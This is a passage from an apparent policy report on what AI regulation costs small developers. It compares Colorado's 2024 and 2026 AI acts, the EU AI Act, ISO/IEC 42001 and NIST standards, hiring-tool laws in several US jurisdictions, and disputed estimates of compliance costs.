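Colorado also started with a demanding law, but it later replaced that law, whereas the EU postponed its own. Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first law in the United States to require AI developers to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*. It covered much the same uses as the EU's list, including hiring, lending, insurance and health care.

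The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required the developer of a CV-screening tool to give customers documentation on the tool's data, its testing for discrimination and its known limits. The developer would also have had to publish a statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination, and to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of learning that the tool had probably discriminated. Employers would have needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment at least once a year. They would also have had to notify applicants, give reasons for rejections and offer an appeal.

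The act had a small-business exemption, but only for deployers. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessments and a public statement if it used the tool as intended and did not train the tool on its own data. The ten-person developer had to produce the same documentation even if all its customers were exempt.

The safe harbor covered developers. A firm had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized framework. This meant following both ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, or an equivalent framework. The firm had to prove all this, so the defense was available mainly to companies that could afford to adopt the standards. Under a simpler protection, a firm that met the act's own requirements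 was presumed to have used reasonable care.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations about its effect on the industry and asked lawmakers to re-examine it. In August 2025 lawmakers delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a lawsuit followed and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, said he would not do so that summer while its replacement was pending. Colorado therefore has little evidence of whether the heavier duties would have worked or what they would have cost.

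Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management program and the impact assessments.

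The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) leaves developers mainly with a duty to inform customers. A developer has to describe its tool's intended uses, the categories of data behind it (as far as it knows them) and its known limitations, and explain how to use and monitor it. It also has to tell customers about material updates, and can do so in public release notes if it notifies each customer of them. It must keep records for three years. Employers have to tell applicants that they use such a tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must explain the tool's role, and applicants can ask for corrections to their data and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

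The table compares the three laws for the developer of a CV-screening tool.

| | EU AI Act, as amended | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Required | Expected as part of reasonable care | Not required |
| Documents | Full technical file, plus instructions for customers | Documentation for customers and a public statement | Information for customers |
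| Reporting to the state | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Discrimination, within 90 days | None |
| Relief for small developers | Simpler forms and procedures, lower cap on fines | None | None |
| Safe harbour | For firms that follow harmonised standards | For firms that follow a recognized framework and fix their violations | None, but usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

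Colorado's 2026 act has neither a size exemption nor a safe harbour, but small firms lose little as a result. The 2024 act's size exemption never covered small developers. Small employers were exempt, but they would still have had to notify applicants, give reasons for rejections and hear appeals, and the 2026 act requires roughly the same of all employers.

Losing the safe harbour also matters less than it seems, because it mainly protected developers against claims that they had breached duties that no longer exist. Complying with the new act is explicitly no defense under other laws, so a developer whose tool discriminates can still be sued under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. Courts must divide the fault between developer and employer. Any contract clause that makes one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination is void. This should help small suppliers in particular,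 since a large customer could otherwise insist on such a clause.

### Which design serves a small firm better

For the ten-person developer, the 2026 act is the cheapest of the three to follow. A competent firm already knows most of what it has to write down, and it need not finish a conformity assessment before its first sale. It can also avoid the act by changing its product, since a tool that only summarizes CVs for a human reader, without scoring, ranking or otherwise steering the decision, generally falls outside it. A growing firm doesn't take on new duties when it reaches a certain size, whereas under the 2024 act an employer would have lost its exemption on hiring its fiftieth employee.

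One advantage of the EU's design for a small firm is that it can use harmonised standards to judge when it has done enough. Colorado's developers have to rely on the attorney general for that guidance. He has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on what employers must disclose after a rejection. The duties start the same day, so firms may have little time to read the rules. Still, the risk of an early penalty looks small. The attorney general must normally offer a chance to fix a violation first, and lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the new work, enough for less than half of one employee.

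Lighter duties for everyone therefore cost a small developer less than heavy duties with relief for small firms. But they also give applicants less protection. Under the 2026 act, nobody has to check whether a hiring tool is biased before employers use it, and an applicant learns about the tool's role only after she may have lost the job because of it. She can then ask for a human review, but a single rejection will seldom reveal a pattern that shows up only across thousands of applications. If Colorado had kept only a requirement to test for bias, it would have protected applicants better than the 2026 act does, with a fraction of the 2024 act's paperwork, though testing is also one of the hardest duties for a ten-person firm.

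## How voluntary standards and overlapping laws add up

Colorado's new law drops the safe harbor for developers that follow ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). A startup may still need to follow one of the two because a customer insists on it. If it sells in several places, it also has to comply with several laws that impose much the same requirements in different words.

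### What the standards ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is free, and NIST issues no certificate for it. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means dealing with the worst problems first. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the framework as widely adopted, but that is little evidence of whether ten-person firms use it.

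To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an organization must write an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, choose controls from a list, justify leaving any out, and audit itself. The standard sets no limit on how biased a hiring tool may be. An outside certifier can check that the organization meets these requirements and issue a certificate, normally for three years with a shorter check each year.

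The EU's harmonised standards cover similar ground but have legal force. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the first, EN 18286, passed this stage on October 14, 2026. EN 18286 covers only the quality-management system and doesn't settle what counts as representative data, the question a maker of hiring tools most needs answered. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging will follow.

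Many firms would have saved money if the European Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for complying with the AI Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had considered the standard but found it unsuitable, partly because ISO and the Act define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, a risk is anything that might affect the organization's objectives, whereas the Act covers risks of harm to people. A startup that bought an ISO certificate to prepare for the Act therefore has some useful procedures but is not presumed to comply.

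The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that develop models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has endorsed the code, so developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's rules on models.

The US arrangements of 2026 cover only the most capable models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers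 to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and rules out mandatory licensing.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method.

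No small developer signed the accord, and a ten-person firm is unlikely to have an independent board committee anyway. The executive order is less clearly limited to large companies, because it sets no threshold for revenue or training compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a small company whose model was unusually good at hacking could in principle be covered. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary process through which developers can find out during development whether a model is covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalized in August.

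### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

Laws can reward firms for following a standard. The EU presumes that firms following harmonised standards comply with the law, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A firm may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that it does. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, warn that officials may come to distrust other evidence, such as an expert's opinion, and treat firms that haven't followed the standards as suspect. This is only a prediction, since the duties for high-risk AI systems have not started. Since January 2026, Texas has had a safe harbor for firms that find their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

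For most startups, customers' contracts probably matter more than any of this. According to a startup guide on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, customers now demand assurances that a service complies with the EU's AI Act where the Act may apply. Kilian and colleagues found that some companies outside the Act's high-risk rules plan to follow the standards anyway, because their customers may be subject to them. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, which suggests that frontier-safety laws will reach smaller companies in the same way. Lawyers' advice and interviews show that this pressure exists, but not how many contracts contain such terms or how often startups lose sales because they lack a certificate.

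Government contracts can make a voluntary standard mandatory for suppliers, as they already have in cybersecurity. NIST wrote a set of security controls called SP 800-171, and the Pentagon then put a clause in its contracts requiring suppliers who handle sensitive information to follow them. A small machine shop that refuses can lose its defense work. For AI standards, this is still mostly a prediction. In the best-known American case of 2026, the government pushed for weaker safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

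Insurers could have a similar effect. Many already ask about measures such as two-step login before they sell cyber insurance, and they could ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way. It is unclear whether they will, because an insurer needs some evidence that certified firms make fewer claims, and the certificate is too new to have provided much.

Courts may turn to standards when they decide what counts as reasonable care. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can require more. Certification to a standard would therefore help a developer in court without guaranteeing a win, and the lack of it could count against the developer. No court is yet known to have used ISO/IEC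 42001 this way.

California has come closest, with its employment discrimination rules. Since October 2025, these rules have made a firm's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant sues. Developers can also be sued directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let an applicant pursue the theory that Workday, which makes screening software, had acted as the employers' agent.

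Developers of frontier models face a different kind of pressure to join voluntary arrangements. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but notes how many procedures it sets up, including the classified tests and the review period. Another law firm's article on Mondaq predicts that taking part may become close to compulsory, because a developer that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives this prediction some support. It reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and that the director of CAISI, the voluntary testing body, joined the talks about restoring access.

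By the simple estimate of delay costs, a small developer that waited the full 30 days would lose about a month's spending.

### What a certificate costs

Nearly all the published prices for ISO/IEC 42001 certification come from companies that sell help with it. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* puts the initial certification at $7,000 to $20,000. The consultancy Elevate Consult reports quotes of $20,000 to $40,000 from the certifier Schellman and about $25,000 to $50,000 from two others, BSI and DNV. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives a range of $5,000 to $25,000 for the audit. It also cites BSI, yet the two ranges citing BSI overlap only at about $25,000. A founder who wants a firm figure will have to ask for a quote.

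CertPro estimates that the audit, preparation, documents and outside help together cost $15,000 to $60,000 for most small and mid-sized organizations and $80,000 to $200,000 or more for large, complex ones. For the invented ten-person firm with $3 million in annual revenue, that is 0.5% to 2% of revenue. For the thousand-person firm with $300 million, even $200,000 is less than 0.1%. Certification is therefore another largely fixed cost. A small firm can reduce it by certifying one product instead of the whole company, but CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* warns that this also limits what the firm can advertise.

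Buying technical standards costs less than the staff time needed to implement them. Kilian and colleagues put the usual price of a standard at €100 to €300. JTC 21 planned about 35 for the AI Act, so a full set would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, although no single firm is likely to need every one. Kilian and colleagues also estimate that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months.

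Harmonised standards may also become free to read. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires access to them because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once the Official Journal has cited it. This should now apply to EN 18286, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offered for sale before the citation. ISO and its sister body IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright. Even if a European standard is free, it may still refer to ISO documents that readers have to buy.

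### Who writes the standards

A firm that helps write a standard learns early what it will require and can object to a clause that only a large company could follow. Few small firms take part. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organizations, from five-person startups to a company of 4,000, and only a small fraction were active in standards work. Small and medium-sized providers said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", mainly because they lacked staff and knowledge. Kilian and colleagues also describe the committees as dominated by large enterprises, often American technology and consulting companies.

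The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the Commission keeps no official statistics and does not know whom the experts work for. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with large clients. The Kilian study is limited too, because its 23 interviews cannot establish who sits on a committee and its co-publisher, the German AI Association, represents AI companies.

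An association called Small Business Standards represents small firms. It leads the working group that developed EN 18286 and receives about €1.65 million a year in EU grants for all its work on standards. This gives small firms real influence, and it probably makes more sense than asking a ten-person company to spend days in committee. *AI Standardisation Request*, from another association, DIGITAL SME, still lists the large number of AI standards among the obstacles for small firms.

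Small firms' comments may also arrive too late to change the first version of a standard. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the deadline for the standards slipped from April 2025 to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC let drafts skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation then go into the next version, which the committee starts immediately after the first is published. Startups get the standard sooner, but they may have to revise their procedures when the second version appears.

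### One hiring tool in five places

Suppose the ten-person firm sells its CV-screening tool in the EU, Colorado, Illinois, New York City and California. The last three have their own hiring rules.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify applicants who live in the city.

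Illinois has two relevant laws. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to give notice when they use AI in hiring. An older law covers AI that analyzes video interviews. It requires employers to notify applicants, tell them how the AI works and obtain their consent (Corbeels 2026, *State AI Laws*). This older law doesn't cover a tool that reads only CVs, but it would if the firm added video interview analysis.

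California applies its existing anti-discrimination law to automated tools and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. Starting in January 2027, separate privacy rules will require larger employers that use these tools to notify applicants.

| Duty | EU | Colorado | Illinois | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias | Required | Not required | Not required | Every year, by an independent auditor | Not required, but relevant in court |
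| Describe the tool to customers | Instructions for use | Required | No | No | No |
| Notify applicants | Required of employers | Before use and after a rejection | Required of employers | Ten business days before use | Larger employers, from 2027 |
| Keep records | Documentation for ten years, logs for at least six months | Three years | No special rule | No special rule | Four years |

Many of the American duties fall on the employer, but a small developer will still do much of the work because it has the technical knowledge and its customers will ask it to. One audit arranged by the developer costs less than separate audits arranged by 60 employers, although the city's rules sometimes require an employer's own data.

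One description of the tool can meet several of these duties. If the firm has written the EU's technical file, it has already described the tool's purpose, data and limits, and can reuse that text for the information Colorado requires it to give customers. One notice can serve applicants everywhere if it contains everything that any of the laws requires and employers send it ten business days ahead. Employers in Colorado also need to send a second notice after a rejection. The firm can keep each type of record for the longest period that applies.

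Bias testing is harder to reuse across laws. A firm can include its New York audit in its EU file, but the audit doesn't cover age or disability and uses American categories of race. The EU lets a firm assess itself, but that assessment doesn't count in New York, which requires an independent auditor.

The laws differ more often than they conflict. The EU makes the firm delete data on applicants' ethnicity once it has corrected a bias, while New York's auditor needs such data every year. These rules concern different applicants, so the firm can follow both by keeping European and American data apart. Correcting a bias takes more care, because American federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The firm can't add points for a disadvantaged group, but it can stop the tool from penalizing career breaks.

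Federal policy may create a sharper conflict. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a statement warning that companies could be breaking federal law if they design chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs. The statement named Colorado's anti-discrimination law as one that might expose companies to liability. Colorado had already replaced that law in May, and the statement was only a proposal that concerned chatbots, not CV-screening tools. A cautious founder might still pay a lawyer to look into it.

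### Adding up the layers

If C₁ to Cₙ are the costs of meeting each of n laws or standards on its own, and R is the cost of the work that the firm can reuse, then:

total cost = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ − R

The firm and the figures below are invented. The figures assume that the firm would test for bias in every state, because discrimination is illegal even where no law requires a test. Each American figure includes $5,000 a year for reading the law and keeping up with changes.

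| Layer | Annual cost on its own | Extra cost after the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Colorado | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Illinois | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| New York City | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| California | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $335,000 | $215,000 |

R is $120,000, and complying in all five places costs 43% more than complying in the EU alone, rather than five times as much. New York adds the most cost of the American layers, even though it is the cheapest on its own, because it requires an independent audit that the firm can't replace with work it has already done.

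Figures on reuse are scarce. CertBetter, an Australian consultancy, describes a healthcare company that already had two other ISO certificates and paid $35,000 in total to add ISO/IEC 42001. It estimates that a similar company without them would have paid $70,000 to $90,000. This is one consultancy's anecdote, but a saving of half or more is plausible because the standards share much of their structure. A startup seeking its first certificate would not get this saving, since it has no earlier certification work to reuse.

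Reusing compliance work doesn't help a firm find out what the law is. If 40 more states copied Illinois's rules exactly, the firm would have almost no new work to do on its product, but at $5,000 per state it would spend another $200,000 a year on reading and checking. The actual cost would be lower because identical laws are quicker to check, but someone would still have to confirm that they were identical and stayed so. Corbeels cites a count of more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. Most bills never become law, and many of these have nothing to do with hiring, so the count is a poor guide to the cost of compliance and a better one to how much a firm has to track.

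Even advice meant for small businesses can be out of date. Corbeels's article, last updated on July 17, 2026, still presents Colorado's 2024 act as current law, two months after the governor signed its replacement. A founder who relied on it would have started preparing impact assessments that Colorado no longer required.

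## What compliance has been found to cost

Nobody has yet measured what the main laws on AI uses cost small developers, because the duties have not started. Colorado's begin in January 2027 and the EU's high-risk duties in December 2027. Until then, estimates have to come from forecasts, surveys of what companies think regulation costs them, or studies of older laws. Economists have studied the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since it took effect in 2018. Their work is the most careful evidence available, although it isn't about AI laws.

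### The study behind the best-known figures

The best-known cost figures for the EU's AI Act come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered while drafting the law. They split each of five requirements that the Commission had suggested in 2020 into tasks, such as checking data or holding meetings, and took the time for each task from tables that the German government uses to estimate the cost of paperwork. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year for one high-risk system.

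| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Renda and colleagues compared this total with a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop, which gives 17%. The percentage is an odd one, since it divides a yearly cost by a development cost that the firm pays once. It also depends heavily on the €170,000. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, trace that figure to price guides from two companies that sell AI services, one of which quotes anything from $6,000 to $300,000 for a custom system. If a startup spent €2 million building its hiring tool, €29,277 would be about 1.5% of the development cost. (Its actual compliance cost would probably be higher, because a more complicated tool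 needs more testing.)

A company that already tests its products and keeps records would pay less. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700. They excluded fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary too much from firm to firm. This makes the figure less useful for small companies. A representative of a startup association told them that startups buy legal advice more often because they have no lawyers of their own.

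Quality management is a separate and much larger cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to set up at the low end and €330,000 at the high end, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Of that annual cost, €62,400 is for oversight, which at the study's wages pays for about one full-time employee, or a tenth of the staff at a firm of ten.

If the invented ten-person firm had revenue of €3 million, setting up and running this system would cost 9% to 13% of that in the first year. From the second year, maintenance and the five requirements together would cost about €100,700, or 3.4% of revenue. That is somewhat less than the $150,000 assumed for the firm, before any legal fees.

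These figures are probably too high for the maker of a hiring tool under the final Act, because they include outside audits, which the maker doesn't need, and predate the Digital Omnibus's simplifications for SMEs. The set-up cost was disputed even in 2021. Renda and colleagues cite one expert, Mr Cobbaert, who put it at €80,000 to €160,000 for an organization of 100 people.

### How 17% became a surcharge on all AI

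In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20% (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Tech Monitor describes the center as part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-industry American think tank.

CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that the center had misused its numbers. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says the center's report treated the 17% as extra overhead on "all AI spending" and probably multiplied it by the highest estimate of European AI investment. The arithmetic fits, since the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion.

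CEPS pointed out that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. It also noted that only a company doing none of the required work already would pay the full 17%. With both corrections, the study's estimate of compliance costs for the EU comes to about €2.4 billion over the five years, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. The think tank's headline figure was therefore 7 to 13 times as high as its source supports.

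Mueller had a reasonable point about the 10%, which was an assumption. His *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (ITIF, 2021) says the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems the law will treat as high-risk. But his own method was worse. He counted whole sectors, such as education and health, and concluded that more than a third of the non-financial economy was high-risk, whereas the Act lists particular uses. In education, for example, the 2021 proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not most other software a school might buy.

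DataGuidance, a legal information service, made the same mistake as the think tank in a headline that put compliance at 17% of "total AI investment costs". The €31 billion figure has also persisted, appearing in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which adds that a company of 50 people making an AI tool for industry could face €320,000 to €600,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

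### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's other well-known estimate is that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS suspects that he added the highest cost of setting up a quality-management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. It objects that a company pays this only if it doesn't already have such a system, and that later products can share the same one. According to ITIF, Commission staff said that including the cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already have a quality-management system.

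This objection is much weaker than the one about the 17%. A medical device maker has a quality-management system, but a ten-person software company probably doesn't, and the €400,000 figure was about small companies. It is a fair upper estimate of what a startup might have paid in its first year under the 2021 proposal. Expressing it as a share of profits is misleading because most of it is a one-off cost. From the second year, the same company would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7% of its profits.

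Both disputes concern the same study. Pellegrino and colleagues show how much a cost estimate can vary even when the company and the law stay the same. They modeled an AI provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue and calculated its compliance costs in four ways.

| Method | Total cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the 2021 cost by the firm's revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
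| Scale it by research and development spending | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Add up software and actual compliance work | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from public innovation centers | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

The first method in effect treats the company as if it made about 135 separate AI systems and had nearly half its staff working on compliance. That is absurd, but the same step produced the €31 billion figure. The third method is the most believable because it starts from what the company would have to do. It leaves out the cost of a risk-management system, though, so €301,200 is too low in that respect. Pellegrino and colleagues call for more research to test their model against real companies.

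*Making digital regulation work*, by Kilian and colleagues, estimates that following the EU's harmonised standards will cost SMEs about €200,000 a year or more, roughly twice what Renda and colleagues' figures imply after the first year. The German AI Association, which co-published the study, wanted fewer standards and a longer deadline, so it had a reason to prefer a high number.

### Official estimates since then

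The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, forecasts that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, and shows how it arrived at each part of that figure.

| Proposed change | Saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | Up to €222.75 million | 222,750 companies each save €1,000 |
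| High-risk duties wait for standards | €68–204 million | Costs would be 34% higher without standards |
| One EU office supervises certain AI systems | €3.7 million | Authorities need 62 fewer staff |
| Small mid-caps write simpler documents | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies each save €2,000 |
| Exempt tools need no registration | €148,500 | 1,485 companies each save €100 |

The largest item, staff training, has the weakest basis. The Commission had never assessed its cost because legislators added the duty themselves, and the figure of €1,000 per company is little more than a guess. The estimate started from a survey in which 36% of respondents put the extra cost between nothing and €10,000 a year. The Commission then lowered it because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway.

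The 34% comes from the same survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by over 80% without standards, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Taking the midpoint of each range, and 80% for the top group, gives an average of 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to 57%. All of these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so an estimate of up to €204 million a year may be based on guesses from as few as 15 companies.

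The final changes to the law were also smaller than the forecast assumed. Legislators kept a weaker version of the training duty and a simplified registration, so companies will save less on both. They also set fixed dates for the high-risk duties, so companies may not get the expected saving from waiting for standards. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

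The Commission assumes that simplified forms save a small mid-cap €2,000 per system, a quarter of its €8,000 documentation and information costs. If SMEs save about as much, that would be 7% of the €29,277. The simplified quality-management option could save far more. The Commission estimates that it would help another 7,000 companies but gives no figure for their savings.

Ireland's Department of Enterprise gave no cost figures in its *SME Test* (2025) for the AI Act. Asked on the form whether the Act is likely to affect small firms more than other companies, the department answered no. But it accepted that small makers of high-risk systems would have similar costs to large ones, and a largely fixed cost is a heavier burden on a smaller firm. The department's stronger point is that most small businesses only use AI for low-risk purposes and will have few duties or none.

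California has published more detailed figures for privacy rules that cover automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the initial cost for a small business at $6,058 to $38,225, followed by $16,377 a year. For a typical business, it puts the initial cost at up to $65,312, followed by $20,431 a year. The small business's yearly cost is about 80% of the typical one's, presumably on much less revenue. The figures don't separate out the cost of the rules on automated decisions.

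California's privacy regulator expects its rules on automated decisionmaking, cybersecurity, and risk assessment to cost 52,326 businesses a total of $4.835 billion over ten years. The estimate was $9.725 billion before the agency narrowed the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Critics who still quote the higher figure are describing rules that California never adopted.

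California's form also includes an estimate of benefits, which is rare. The estimate is $282 billion over ten years, mainly from less cybercrime. This is hard to take at face value, because the form lists lower benefits for a stricter alternative ($186 billion) and a higher cost for a less strict one ($7.8 billion) than for the adopted rules. Perhaps the agency updated its figures for the rules but not for the alternatives.

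On the same form, the agency predicts that the rules will eliminate 92,000 jobs in 2028 and create 358,000 in 2037. Opponents and supporters can therefore each quote a favorable figure from one official model. The later jobs depend on large benefits that may not appear, while businesses will have to pay the initial costs either way.

### What companies report

Surveys can pick up costs that a forecast misses, such as a dropped feature, but their results depend on who asks and on what the respondents count as regulation. ACT | The App Association, which lobbies for app developers, commissioned two surveys from the polling company TechnoMetrica, covering more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in the EU, the UK and the US. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding.

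Among European and British developers, 58% said regulation had delayed their launches, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply. Of the firms with delays, 45% reported higher costs and nearly 30% had lost clients. But 44% of American developers also reported delays from regulation, although most called them moderate. The difference in reported delays is therefore 14 percentage points.

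The survey provides little evidence about the AI Act in particular. The Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet, and ACT also blames privacy law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. One of ACT's EU members complains that Apple's new features reach him late. The delay may hurt his business, but the dispute is mainly about competition between platforms and has little to do with AI safety.

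ACT's most quotable result is that delays cost each European or British firm an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. No firm reported such a loss. ACT calculated it from a formula, and most of the total is savings that firms supposedly missed because they got AI models late:

missed savings = operating costs × length of delay × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70

ACT's first two factors are the share of firms that save money with AI and the share that face delays. ACT then assumes that half the savings depend on the delayed models and that firms recover 30% of the loss in other ways. At operating costs of $1.75 million, a three-month delay costs $78,000 and a one-year delay costs $313,000.

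The formula leaves out how much money AI saves, so it treats AI as if it eliminated all of a firm's operating costs. European and British firms in the same survey reported a median saving of 8.9%, and using that figure reduces the missed savings to between $7,000 and $28,000. ACT also adds $31,000 to $62,000 for revenue from lost clients, so the corrected total is about $38,000 to $90,000, or roughly a quarter to a third of the published one. Even that is too high for a firm that only uses AI or only develops it, because according to ACT's notes, the missed savings apply to firms that use AI and the lost revenue to firms that develop it.

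*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, a 2023 paper by Wu and Liu, describes the experience of PerceptIn, a startup that made self-driving vehicles. It puts the compliance cost of an average deployment at about $344,000, roughly 2.3 times the $150,000 cost of research and development.

These were expenses the company had already paid, which makes them better evidence than a forecast. But PerceptIn is a single company, and Liu founded it. Its costs came largely from rules for vehicles on public roads, where a fault can kill somebody and each location may need its own approval. A CV-screening startup can sell the same software to 60 customers without testing it again at each customer's location. The case is a warning for small firms that put AI into physical products, but it is a poor guide to the costs of firms that sell only software.

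### What the GDPR did to companies

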